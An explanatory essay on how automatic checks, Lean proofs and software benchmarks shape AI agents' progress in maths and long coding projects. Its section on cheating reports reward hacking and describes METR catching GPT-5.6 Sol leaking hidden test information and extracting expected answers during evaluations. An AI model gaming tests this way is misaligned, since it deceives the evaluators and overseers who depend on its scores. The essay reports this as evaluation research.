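Three short calculations show how much a check is worth to a model at work. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, and a perfect checker accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. The chance that at least one of 60 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

A model that fails 19 times out of 20 has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 attempts, if the attempts are independent. A model that misreads the problem the same way each time will fail all 60, just as GPT-5 failed every attempt at some of METR's tasks.

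Now suppose the checker also passes 5% of wrong answers. Out of 10,000 attempts, 500 are right and 9,500 are wrong. The checker accepts the 500 right answers and 475 of the wrong ones, so only 51% of the accepted answers are right. More attempts don't raise that share, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion. On a harder problem that the model solves 1% of the time, only 17% of the accepted answers would be right.

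Checks also let an agent repair mistakes during a long job. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 200-step job without an error only 13% of the time, since 0.99²⁰⁰ is about 0.13. If it catches and repairs 95% of its errors, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.05%, and

0.9995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

If the model repairs 95% of its errors, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success rises from 69 to nearly 1,400, a factor of 20. The match with Greenblatt's estimate is a coincidence, because the 95% figure is arbitrary, but the example shows that a gap of that size doesn't require the model to be any better at a single step. Repairing 99% of errors instead of 95% would allow jobs five times longer still. Greenblatt expects horizons on such tasks to grow faster than exponentially because small improvements in repair add more and more length as an agent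 gets close to repairing every error.

### Games, simulators and the real world

How far a model can use these advantages depends on how many resources a check takes, how soon it gives a result, and how closely it agrees with what people actually want (its fidelity).

| Source of feedback | Cost of one check | Usual wait | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Almost nothing | Seconds | Exact, because the rules define success |
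| Proof checker | Very low | Seconds to hours | Exact for the statement as written in code |
| Unit tests | Very low | Seconds to minutes | Good for the behaviour that the tests cover |
| Physical simulator | Low to high | Seconds to days | Depends on what the simulator leaves out |
| Laboratory experiment | Materials, equipment and skilled labour | Hours to months | High, but measurements contain errors |
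| Business result | Lost sales if the idea is bad | Weeks to years | Real, but many other things affect it |

All three conditions are favourable in games. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero is a Go program unrelated to language models. In 2017 it started with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years.

Physical simulators can be almost as fast, but they simplify the physics. In 2019 OpenAI trained a neural network to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand, while an ordinary program worked out which faces to turn. The network gathered about 13,000 years of experience in simulation. No simulator could reproduce the friction of the real fingers exactly, so OpenAI randomly varied the friction, the cube's size and weight, and other properties so that the network would learn to cope with a wide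 range of conditions. On the real hand, it completed 60% of attempts at scrambles that needed 15 turns and 20% of attempts at the hardest scrambles, which needed 26.

Business results measure what a company really wants, but with a great deal of noise. Suppose an online shop wants to know whether a new page raises the share of visitors who buy something from 2.0% to 2.1%. A standard formula gives the number of visitors who must see each version:

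n ≈ 16p(1 − p) / δ² = 16 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.001² ≈ 314,000

Here p is the current share, δ is the difference to detect, and the test has an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size. A large shop can run a few such tests, but scoring 10,000 training attempts this way would require more than three billion visitors.

A small experiment can sometimes stand in for a large one. In one of Anthropic's regular tests, a model must speed up code that trains a small language model, and it is scored on how fast the code runs. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 made the code 16.5 times as fast on average, and estimated that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. This is a strong result on a task that suits repeated trial and error. Greenblatt points out in the Redwood Research essay that many improvements to a full-scale training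 run are much harder to check, because testing whether the resulting model is still as good takes an expensive experiment.

### Mathematics and machine-checked proofs

Models have gone further in mathematics than in any other field with exact checks. Some tests, such as Epoch AI's collection of very hard problems, FrontierMath, require only a final answer, which a program can check. Leading models solved under 2% of the FrontierMath problems when it appeared in 2024. By October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI's models had become too capable for the company's existing maths benchmarks, so it gave them open research problems.

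Proofs are harder to grade than final answers. In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao thought olympiad problems were too difficult for AI to solve in real time, and said of training on long proofs, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those." The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model then earned 35 of 42 points on that summer's olympiad problems. The model used no code or mathematical software, and three former medallists graded its proofs. OpenAI disclosed little about the training, so it isn't clear what replaced human graders there.

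Proofs written in Lean, a programming language for proofs, can be checked without graders. A Lean proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can check each one against the rules of logic. A writer can mark a missing step with the word "sorry", and a proof with no such gaps is complete. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had each been open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean versions of all ten had no gaps. However, people did some of the work. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, staff helped prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean.

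Models soon became much better at translating mathematics into Lean. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in May a Meta project to convert 26 textbooks produced results full of errors. In early September a group of Anthropic's agents converted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, writing about 13 million lines of code, and experts accepted the result. By November Anthropic could do the same job in 30 hours. A start-up, Axiom Math, converted the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. This ability is useful beyond building mathematics libraries, because a model that can translate its own argument into Lean can check it while it works.

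Checking OpenAI's largest release of mathematical results still depended heavily on people reading the proofs. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, after posing about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took an average of about three hours of computation in ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), while Quanta reports that about a third of all results had one.

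The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. A complete Lean proof would have exposed this kind of error. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the collection to be correct or repairable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the part of the collection without Lean proofs.

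If the model failed on about 3,600 of the 4,000 problems, and a less exact review passed 5% of those failures, the collection would contain about 180 false results, so he has reason to worry. The real rate could be much lower or higher. Human experts are also slow to check the results. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a formal proof, and he warned that acceptance would take time.

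A complete Lean proof establishes only that the statement written in Lean is true, so people still have to confirm that it is the statement they meant. In Lean's public contest for AI systems, for example, a program checks the solutions, but people review each new problem. A paper published with a Lean proof may also fail to match it. In September OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids, and published a Lean proof with it. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean code didn't match the argument in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen believes the code does contain a valid solution. If he is right, OpenAI has solved the problem, though the paper's explanation of the solution may be wrong.

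### New ability or more reliable ability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it solve more reliably the ones it could already solve now and then. They test this by giving a model many attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. If c of n attempts at a problem succeed, researchers estimate it as

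pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen attempts are failures.

Yue and colleagues (2025) found that base models, which haven't had this training, catch up with their trained versions when both get enough attempts. Many researchers concluded that the training mainly helps a model find solutions it could already produce, and makes its attempts less varied.

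Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the source of the gain in a small open model, Qwen3-4B, using 120 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics contest. They had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens, which happened at about 4% of positions. In another test, their only change was to make the base model begin its answer with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word.

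| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, beginning with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Base model with the trained model's choice at 4% of positions | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

A single opening word produced about a third of the gain, even though it contains no mathematics. The trained model's answers were twice as long as the base model's, and an opening like "Alright" probably leads the base model into a slower style of working that it had already learned. The combination of the two models also kept more variety. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone.

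The other replacements are weaker evidence that the training added nothing new. Using its own top choice at the same positions, the base model solved only 14.7% of problems in one attempt, so the trained model's particular choices mattered. A club chess player would also play much better if a grandmaster chose one move in 25, but that wouldn't show that grandmasters know little more than club players.

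When k is high, some of a weak model's success may come from luck or faulty reasoning, which the checker can't detect. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would find the right one within 256 attempts about 23% of the time.

By contrast, Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a small model for much longer than usual and on more varied tasks. They report that it solved some problems that its base model failed to solve no matter how many attempts it had. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests that this happens because training makes a model better at the small steps it can already do, which lets it combine them into long solutions it had never produced.

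Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of solving the whole problem is 0.5²⁰, about one in a million, so even 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises the success rate to 90% per step, the model solves the problem 12% of the time. Training has only made each step more reliable, but in practice the model can now solve a problem it couldn't before. The two sides may therefore disagree more about whether a one-in-a-million chance counts as an ability than about what training does.

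How much training helps a user depends on whether the user can check answers. With a perfect checker and a large budget, a base model's occasional success can be enough, and the variety lost in training is a real drawback. A user without a checker has to rely on a single answer, so nearly doubling the success rate is a large benefit. Zhang and colleagues tested one small model on contest problems. Companies now train their leading models on far longer tasks, and public experiments provide little evidence about what that adds.

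### Cheating and faulty checks

Training against a checker rewards whatever the checker accepts. Suppose a model solves a task correctly in one attempt out of 20, but uses a trick that fools the tests in one out of five. Four in five of the rewarded attempts then use the trick, and training makes it more common. Researchers call this reward hacking. Faulty checks can also reject correct solutions, as OpenAI found in its audit of SWE-bench Verified, and training against such checks would discourage those solutions.

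Models also exploit checks during evaluations. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored the runs with cheating.

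| How METR scored runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of the three methods measures what the model could do by legitimate means. Counting the runs as failures assumes that it couldn't have solved those tasks legitimately, which is probably wrong for some of them. Counting the runs as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving the runs out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that determine the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the figures robust. It judged from other benchmark results shared by OpenAI that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

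METR also suspects that a task's instructions and scaffold affect how often models cheat, so GPT-5.6 Sol's rate isn't fixed. It could only count the cheating it detected, so a model whose cheating was harder to detect would have received a longer time horizon under METR's usual rule.

### Rubrics and model judges

Most work has no checker at all, so developers try to build one from a model that reads an answer and grades it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how such a judge fails when another model trains against it. Asking people to grade every answer would have been too expensive, so they used one large model to represent the true preferences. They trained smaller judges to imitate its verdicts, then trained a language model to please the small judges. The true score followed this formula:

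R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far training has moved the language model from its starting point, α is the initial benefit, and β reflects how quickly the judge's errors reduce that benefit. The true score rises until log d reaches α/β − 1 and then falls. The judge's score keeps rising, so developers who see only that score can't tell when to stop training. Larger judges delayed the fall in the true score but didn't prevent it.

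A rubric narrows the judge's task. An expert lists specific criteria, a model marks each as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The CL-bench answer about the drone delivery met two of its four criteria. It fails under all-or-nothing scoring, but a rubric with equal weights would give it a reward of 0.5, so training could favour it over an answer that met none.

Gunjal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Training with rubrics improved scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, by up to 31% relative to training with a judge that gave each answer a single overall grade. The relative improvement was 7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with definite answers. On HealthBench, a model grades answers against rubrics that doctors wrote, so part of the larger gain may come from learning to write answers that satisfy a rubric.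 Only doctors reading the answers could establish how much of the gain would help a patient.

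## Long software projects

Automated tests can check a program without an expert reading the code, so agents can work on software for days with little supervision. They have built some programs far larger than their context windows. Most of these are copies of existing software, with hundreds or thousands of tests to show where the copy is wrong. Agents do much worse at adding new features to large programs that other people wrote.

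### How agents built a C compiler

In early 2026, 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. They produced 100,000 lines of Rust code in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, according to *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* by Carlini, the Anthropic researcher who ran the project. At roughly 10 tokens a line, the compiler's code would fill a million-token context window.

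Carlini started with a short specification for a compiler written from scratch that was compatible with GCC, the standard free C compiler, and could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. He settled a few points of the internal design and left the rest to the agents. He put most of his effort into the tests, collecting existing test suites for C compilers and writing scripts to build well-known programs with the new compiler. When he saw the agents make a kind of mistake that the tests missed, he added tests for it.

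Each agent had its own copy of the code and went through the same cycle:

1. It read the notes that earlier sessions had left and chose a problem, usually a failing test.
2. It claimed the problem by adding a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same one, the version-control software forced the second to choose another.
3. It wrote or repaired code and ran the tests.
4. It fetched the other agents' changes, merged them with its own, resolved any conflicts and uploaded the result.
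5. It removed its claim and the session ended. A loop then started a new session with an empty context window.

Agents used the notes to continue the project from one session to the next. Agents stuck on a bug often kept a list of the fixes that had failed. Because the agents had limited context, Carlini made the tests print only a few lines and put the details in a log file, where a simple search would find every error. Agents left alone would spend hours running tests, so he added an option to run a random 1% or 10% of them. The sample differed between agents, but each agent kept the same one throughout so that it could see whether its own changes had broken anything.

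No agent directed the others. This worked well while hundreds of tests were failing for unrelated reasons, because each agent could work on a different one. It stopped working when they reached the Linux kernel, which is in effect one large test. All the agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini solved this by using GCC to locate the faults. A new script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it failed, the script could recompile some of those files with GCC and test again. Halving the number of possible files each time would find one bad file among 4,000 in 12 steps. Because the script chose the files at random, the agents now found different bugs and could work in parallel again. Some pairs of files failed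 only in combination, and finding those took a further search.

The project cost just under $20,000. The agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, about 140 times the length of the finished compiler, which suggests that most of their output was reasoning, commands and code they later replaced. The compiler can build Linux for three types of processor, as well as the PostgreSQL database and the game Doom, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Carlini doesn't estimate how long a person would have needed, but he says building it himself would have cost far more.

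The compiler is still a long way from replacing GCC. Even with all its optimisations on, it produces less efficient code than GCC does with optimisations off. It relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, because the code it generates for that stage exceeds 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. Carlini tried hard to fix several such faults but didn't fully succeed, because new features and repairs often broke parts that had worked. He rates the compiler's source code as reasonable but nowhere near what an expert would write.

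Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, also reviewed the code. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that he was generally impressed and concluded that design and stewardship matter more when writing code is automated. The agents had no internet access, but Claude's training data presumably included the source code of other C compilers, so the project doesn't show that the agents could build an equally large program of an unfamiliar kind.

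### MirrorCode

Carlini chose one project, and a single success doesn't show how often agents would succeed at others. MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, gives agents 25 existing programs to rebuild, including data tools, interpreters for programming languages and cryptography software. In *MirrorCode*, Rein (2026) presented the preliminary results in April as evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take weeks.

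The agent gets a copy of the original program that it can run but not read, along with the documentation and a set of example tests. It can run the example tests at any time, and it can try any input on the original and compare the output with its own version's. A task counts as solved only if the agent's version produces exactly the same output as the original on every test. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests so that an agent can't pass by storing a table of answers. It scores the new program on a separate system that doesn't contain the original. The scaffold uses compaction to keep a single agent working beyond its context window.

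In the best-known result, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a set of bioinformatics tools with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that this took 14 hours and cost $251, with no human help. Epoch AI, which developed the benchmark, guesses that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, so the model cost between $0.37 and $3.14 for each hour of work it replaced. The new version failed one of 2,001 tests, so it doesn't count as a solution under the benchmark's rule. The fault affected an unusual case in a minor command for editing dates, and Epoch AI reasonably calls the result near-perfect.

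When Epoch AI launched the full benchmark in June 2026, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 32%. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that all the models reliably rebuilt the small programs but none rebuilt any of the large ones. The hardest tasks would take an engineer weeks to months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). One agent worked on one of the largest for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600, and must have failed, since no model solved any of the large tasks. Failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests.

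Nearly all of the programs are open-source, so models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI found that agents rebuilt several programs without showing signs of memorisation and failed to rebuild some despite showing them. Recall is therefore unlikely to explain most of the results, though Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped. The current leaderboard reduces the problem further by having agents write most programs in both Go and Ada, which has much less public code. An agent writing in Ada can't simply reproduce a Go program from memory, though remembering the design would still help.

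### Greenblatt's projects and the Bun port

Ryan Greenblatt ran two larger projects, which he describes in the Redwood Research essay without naming the software. He estimates that either would take people 3 to 30 years to complete and that the agents did 3 to 12 months of that work, or between 1% and a third of it. One program came close to a large commercial product in some respects, or even beat it, but had bugs and missing features. The other looked likely to end up mostly worse than the best free software of its kind. Both had low-quality code, though Greenblatt says he has since found methods that would have made it mostly acceptable.

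He gave the agents more help than the MirrorCode agents had. He spent an hour or two writing guidance on what to build and how to measure progress, and reused part of it for other tasks. The agents tended to stop before trying any serious improvements, so he reminded them to continue. He also reminded them to work on the right measures and clean up their code. He thinks 15 minutes of human advice each day would improve the results considerably, because the agents often made mistakes that were obvious to someone who barely knew the project.

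Greenblatt also gave his agents an AI research task that involved improving something experts had already optimised. Progress was still easy to measure, but the agents achieved only a few days' to just over a week's worth of work. They spent most of their time making small adjustments and were poor at finding good ideas or choosing between them. This suggests that being able to measure progress easily is of limited use when an agent can't think of promising ideas to test.

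His estimates also depend heavily on how often an agent must succeed. He expected that by the end of 2026, agents would have a 50% time horizon of years or even decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon closer to hours or days.

The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, involved the most code of these projects. Moving its 535,496 lines from the language Zig to Rust took 11 days, at nearly 49,000 lines a day. The original code is about five times the size of the largest context windows. Willison notes that Lattner saw rewriting and translating software as work that AI is taking over. A port is the most favourable kind of large project for an agent, because the original code answers most design questions and the tests of its behaviour still apply. The number of lines is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. Rebuilding gotree involved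 about 3% as much code, but the agent had to work out the structure itself.

### Four benchmarks

People who publish demonstrations choose the project and often help when the agents get stuck. Benchmarks give many models the same tasks without that help. Four recent benchmarks differ mainly in how much information the agent gets about the program it has to write. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) gives recent scores for NL2Repo-Bench, and the other three results come from *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), *RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

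| Benchmark | What the agent gets | What the score measures | Best result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo-Bench | A written description of a Python project and an empty folder | Average share of the original project's tests passed | Claude Opus 5, 75.3% | November 2026 |
| Zero2Repo | Detailed requirements, the exact commands and functions to provide, and an empty folder | Projects that pass every hidden test | GPT-6 Astra, 15 of 17 | October 2026 |
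| RoadmapBench | An existing program and a list of features for its next version | Upgrades that pass the tests for every feature | Claude Opus 4.7, 39.1% | May 2026 |
| LoLBench | A very large existing program and a proposal for changing it | Changes that pass every test of new and old behaviour | Claude Opus 5, 14% | Autumn 2026 |

NL2Repo-Bench has 104 projects. Yang and colleagues point out that it restores the original project's tests and the files that control installation before scoring an attempt, so an agent isn't penalized for getting the installation wrong. Opus 5's score of 75.3% is an average that includes partial credit for programs that pass most of their tests, so it isn't the share of projects Opus 5 finished.

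Training on similar tasks greatly raises this score. *From Repositories to Training Environments* describes training a small open model on successful attempts at rebuilding 5,577 other projects. The model's score rose from 23.8% to 46.4%, slightly above GPT-5.5's 45.1%. On four other tests of software and command-line work, it gained only 1.3 to 6.8 points. Much of what it learned therefore seems specific to rebuilding projects from a description, and a high score on this benchmark may be weak evidence of skill at other software work.

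**Zero2Repo** is stricter, since one failed test means no credit. The agent must also make the software install and run, and it never sees the tests. Typically, a program that reads configuration files might have to let the user choose how it converts decimal numbers, without affecting whole numbers. GPT-6 Astra solved 15 of the 17 tasks in Codex, in an average of 15 minutes and for under $5 each. It solved 12 in another scaffold, OpenCode. Each combination of model and scaffold had only one attempt per task, so part of that difference may be luck.

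Most failed attempts came close to passing. Astra's two failed attempts in Codex passed 505 of 507 tests and 308 of 320. Across the 18 combinations of model and scaffold that Yang and colleagues tested, 121 completed attempts failed, and 95 of those passed at least 90% of the tests. Another 51 attempts had no full result, mostly because the agent ran out of time or stopped without submitting anything.

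Eleven of the tasks come from famous projects that were very likely in the models' training data. Across the published results for all 18 combinations, agents succeeded in 51% of attempts on those eleven tasks and 31% on the other six. Familiarity may explain part of the gap, but the six could also be harder, since they include a navigation program in C that no agent solved.

**RoadmapBench** starts from a real program as it stood at one release, and the agent must add what its developers added in the next. The median upgrade changed about 3,700 lines in 51 files and had five separate targets. Each target k has a weight w_k, and the agent's partial score is

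s = Σ w_k r_k / Σ w_k

where r_k is 1 if the target's tests pass and 0 if they don't. An agent that completes four of five equally weighted targets gets 0.8, but the task still counts as unresolved. Opus 4.7 had an average partial score of 0.692. If it had passed each of five targets with that probability, independently of the others, it would have finished only 16% of the upgrades rather than 39.1%. Its failures must therefore cluster, so that it completes some upgrades entirely and does badly on others. Anthropic has since released Opus 5 and 5.5, which would probably score higher.

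**LoLBench** is the hardest of the four and the closest to what experienced developers do on established software. Its 100 tasks come from systems such as the Python language and Kubernetes, which manages programs running across many computers. The systems average 2.4 million lines of code, or about 24 million tokens. For each task, the agent reads a proposal of around 5,000 words that the developers wrote before making the change. In it, they explain what they want and outline a design, but usually don't specify which parts of the system to edit. The developers' own changes averaged about 5,500 lines in 65 files.

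Agents failed mostly because they missed some of the places that needed changing. Each agent opened between 46 and 86% of the existing files that the developers had changed, and nearly all the agents edited only 37 to 65% of those files. Peng and colleagues then gave three agents, one each in Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, a list of the files in the developers' solution and a description of its functions.

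| Model | Solved from the proposal | Solved with the added description |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 14% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1% | 17% |

With the description, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved more tasks than Opus 5 did without it, at about a seventeenth of the cost. The description therefore helped the cheap model more than switching to one of the strongest available models would have. Even with the description, Opus 5 failed two-thirds of the tasks, so writing the code was a serious obstacle in addition to working out what to change.

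### What the successes have in common

Agents do best when they have an existing program to copy. They can check the original to find out exactly what the new program should do. The C compiler's agents could check GCC, and the MirrorCode agents could run the program they were rebuilding. A LoLBench agent has only a proposal, and must infer whatever the proposal leaves out from 2.4 million lines of code. LoLBench provides the best evidence that knowing exactly what to build matters, because the same agents attempted the same tasks with and without the added description.

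Complete tests also help, especially when the agent can run them. A Zero2Repo agent that passes 505 of 507 hidden tests can't detect the two failures. If it could see them, it would probably fix them, as the compiler's agents did with failing tests for two weeks. Even with visible tests, though, no model could finish MirrorCode's largest programs.

Agents are also more likely to succeed when they can build and test the parts of a program separately. In RoadmapBench, the best model's success rate fell from 48% on upgrades that changed the fewest files to 19% on those that changed the most. On average across models, agents passed 64% of bug-fix targets but only 36% of targets that required a new component, which usually has to connect with several existing ones.

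Bigger projects are harder even when the agent starts from nothing. *From Repositories to Training Environments* measures the scope of a project as

S = log₁₀(lines of code) + log₁₀(1 + D) − 2

where D is the number of outside packages the project needs. A project with 10,000 lines and nine packages has a scope of 3. When Qwen3.8-Max attempted thousands of projects, it fully succeeded in 23.0% of attempts in the fifth with the smallest scope and 13.4% in the fifth with the largest. That is a clear decline but a fairly gentle one, which fits the idea that size alone isn't the main difficulty.

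Differences in budget could explain some of the contrast between the benchmarks. MirrorCode now allows each attempt seven days and 10 billion tokens, while LoLBench allows six hours and Zero2Repo two. But Opus 5 in Claude Code used an average of only 58 minutes on LoLBench. It usually seems to have stopped because nothing indicated that the work was unfinished, so more time would probably not have helped much without better tests.

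### Is a large project really one long task?

A sceptic could argue that the C compiler was a couple of thousand short tasks rather than one long one. METR counts a set of a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task, and the compiler was similar in that agents could fix most of the failing tests separately, and the average session cost only $10. On this view, the months of human work the agents replaced are evidence of how many tasks there were, but not that any of them was hard.

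The Linux kernel example supports the sceptic. When the work no longer divided easily, 16 agents were no more useful than one, and a person had to find a new way to divide it.

The usual reply is that the parts of a program have to work together, unlike separate maths problems. A thousand programmers couldn't write a compiler in an hour, because they would first have to agree on how its parts exchange information. The agents chose most of that structure themselves, kept to it through nearly 2,000 sessions and merged each other's changes. In MirrorCode, a single agent does the whole job without anyone dividing it up in advance. People also complete large projects by dividing them, and we don't usually conclude that they have only done short tasks.

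This shows that the agents did more than a series of separate small tasks, but it doesn't show that they have a time horizon of several months. The average change in LoLBench is about a third as long as gotree, and the best agent completes one in seven of these changes. Opus 4.7 finished a project of 2 to 17 weeks because most of it could be done and checked in pieces. It probably couldn't have done the same amount of work on one tightly connected problem.

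How divisible a project is can be measured. *From Repositories to Training Environments* defines the coupling of a program as

C = R / N²

where N is the number of functions and R is the number of pairs in which the first function can reach the second through a chain of calls, counting each function as reaching itself. Take a program of 200 functions in 20 separate groups of ten, where every function can reach all the others in its group. R is 20 × 10², or 2,000, so C is 0.05. If all 200 could reach one another, C would be 1. Comparing agents' success on projects of equal size but different coupling would test the sceptic's claim directly. The measure would still miss connections that don't involve calls, such as two parts of a program that expect the same date format.

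### Code that passes tests but not review

All these scores come from tests of what a program does. People who maintain software also care about whether they can understand its code and change it later. METR first compared the two standards in its 2025 *Research Update*, in which an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two open-source projects and passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. The researchers read 15 of its patches (proposed changes to the code), including four that had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to use. They estimated that the four passing patches needed 26 minutes of repairs on average, about a third of the time the original developers had taken to do such tasks from scratch.

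That was a very small sample, and the reviewers didn't work on the projects. In March 2026 METR published a better study using SWE-bench Verified, the set of bug reports that OpenAI audited. Four active maintainers of three of its projects reviewed 296 patches from agents running five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. All but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers said whether they would merge each patch (accept it into the project), without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

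The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% scores 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the average gap was 35 points.

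Some of the rejected patches were too wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem, even though they passed the tests. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than Anthropic's models. The gap between the two scores seemed to widen over time, but METR considers this weak evidence because the trend was no longer clear when it looked only at models that were the best available when released.

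METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, while human developers usually revise a patch after feedback, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The maintainers also couldn't run their normal automatic checks, and they may have recognised human patches already in their projects.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. OpenAI's audit found faulty tests, so some good patches may have been counted as failures. METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. If such errors are more common than that sample suggests, the true gap between the two scores is smaller.

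The human patches in this study changed only about 17 lines on average, so the study can't show how maintainers would judge a program of 100,000 lines. Poor code probably matters more in a long project, because the agent has to keep building on what it wrote earlier. Snorkel AI runs a benchmark that measures how code quality declines as a program develops, with 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. The leading entries, which use models as recent as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, solve 14 to 16% of the checkpoints under the strictest scoring and 66 to 74% under the most lenient. Current agents apparently get the main behaviour right most of the time, but usually miss or break something else.

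## Work without clear, fast feedback

Automatic tests find many of a program's faults within minutes, though they miss poor design. Much professional work has no such tests. Lee points out that a workplace task often depends on other people's work, its goal may change, and colleagues may disagree about whether it was done well. The best evidence on how agents handle such work comes from AI research, because AI companies already delegate a lot of it to agents. Some of that research gets feedback quickly, since timing a piece of code takes seconds, but it can take months to find out whether a research question was worth asking. This evidence may not apply to law or nursing, where agents have been used far less.

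### METR's November 2026 tests

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that when progress was easy to verify, agents at AI companies completed projects that would take experts days or weeks, such as rebuilding existing software, finding security flaws and optimising code. They did much worse on hard-to-verify work that called for strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating what an opponent would do.

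In November METR updated its time-horizon measurements. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that time horizons double every 3.6 months, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. Horizons would grow about tenfold in a year at the central rate, but anywhere from roughly fivefold to fiftyfold across the interval, so the estimate is imprecise. The interval also contains both doubling times from Time Horizon 1.1, 89 and 131 days, so the new estimate is not evidence that progress has sped up or slowed down since then.

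METR estimates that some tasks in the new suite would take people far longer than those in the original. Such estimates are sometimes off by more than a factor of four. If the long tasks take people half as long as METR thinks, the latest horizons are about twice as high as they should be, a difference of less than four months of progress. Errors of this size therefore affect the trend fairly little, though they can make the horizon of any one model substantially wrong.

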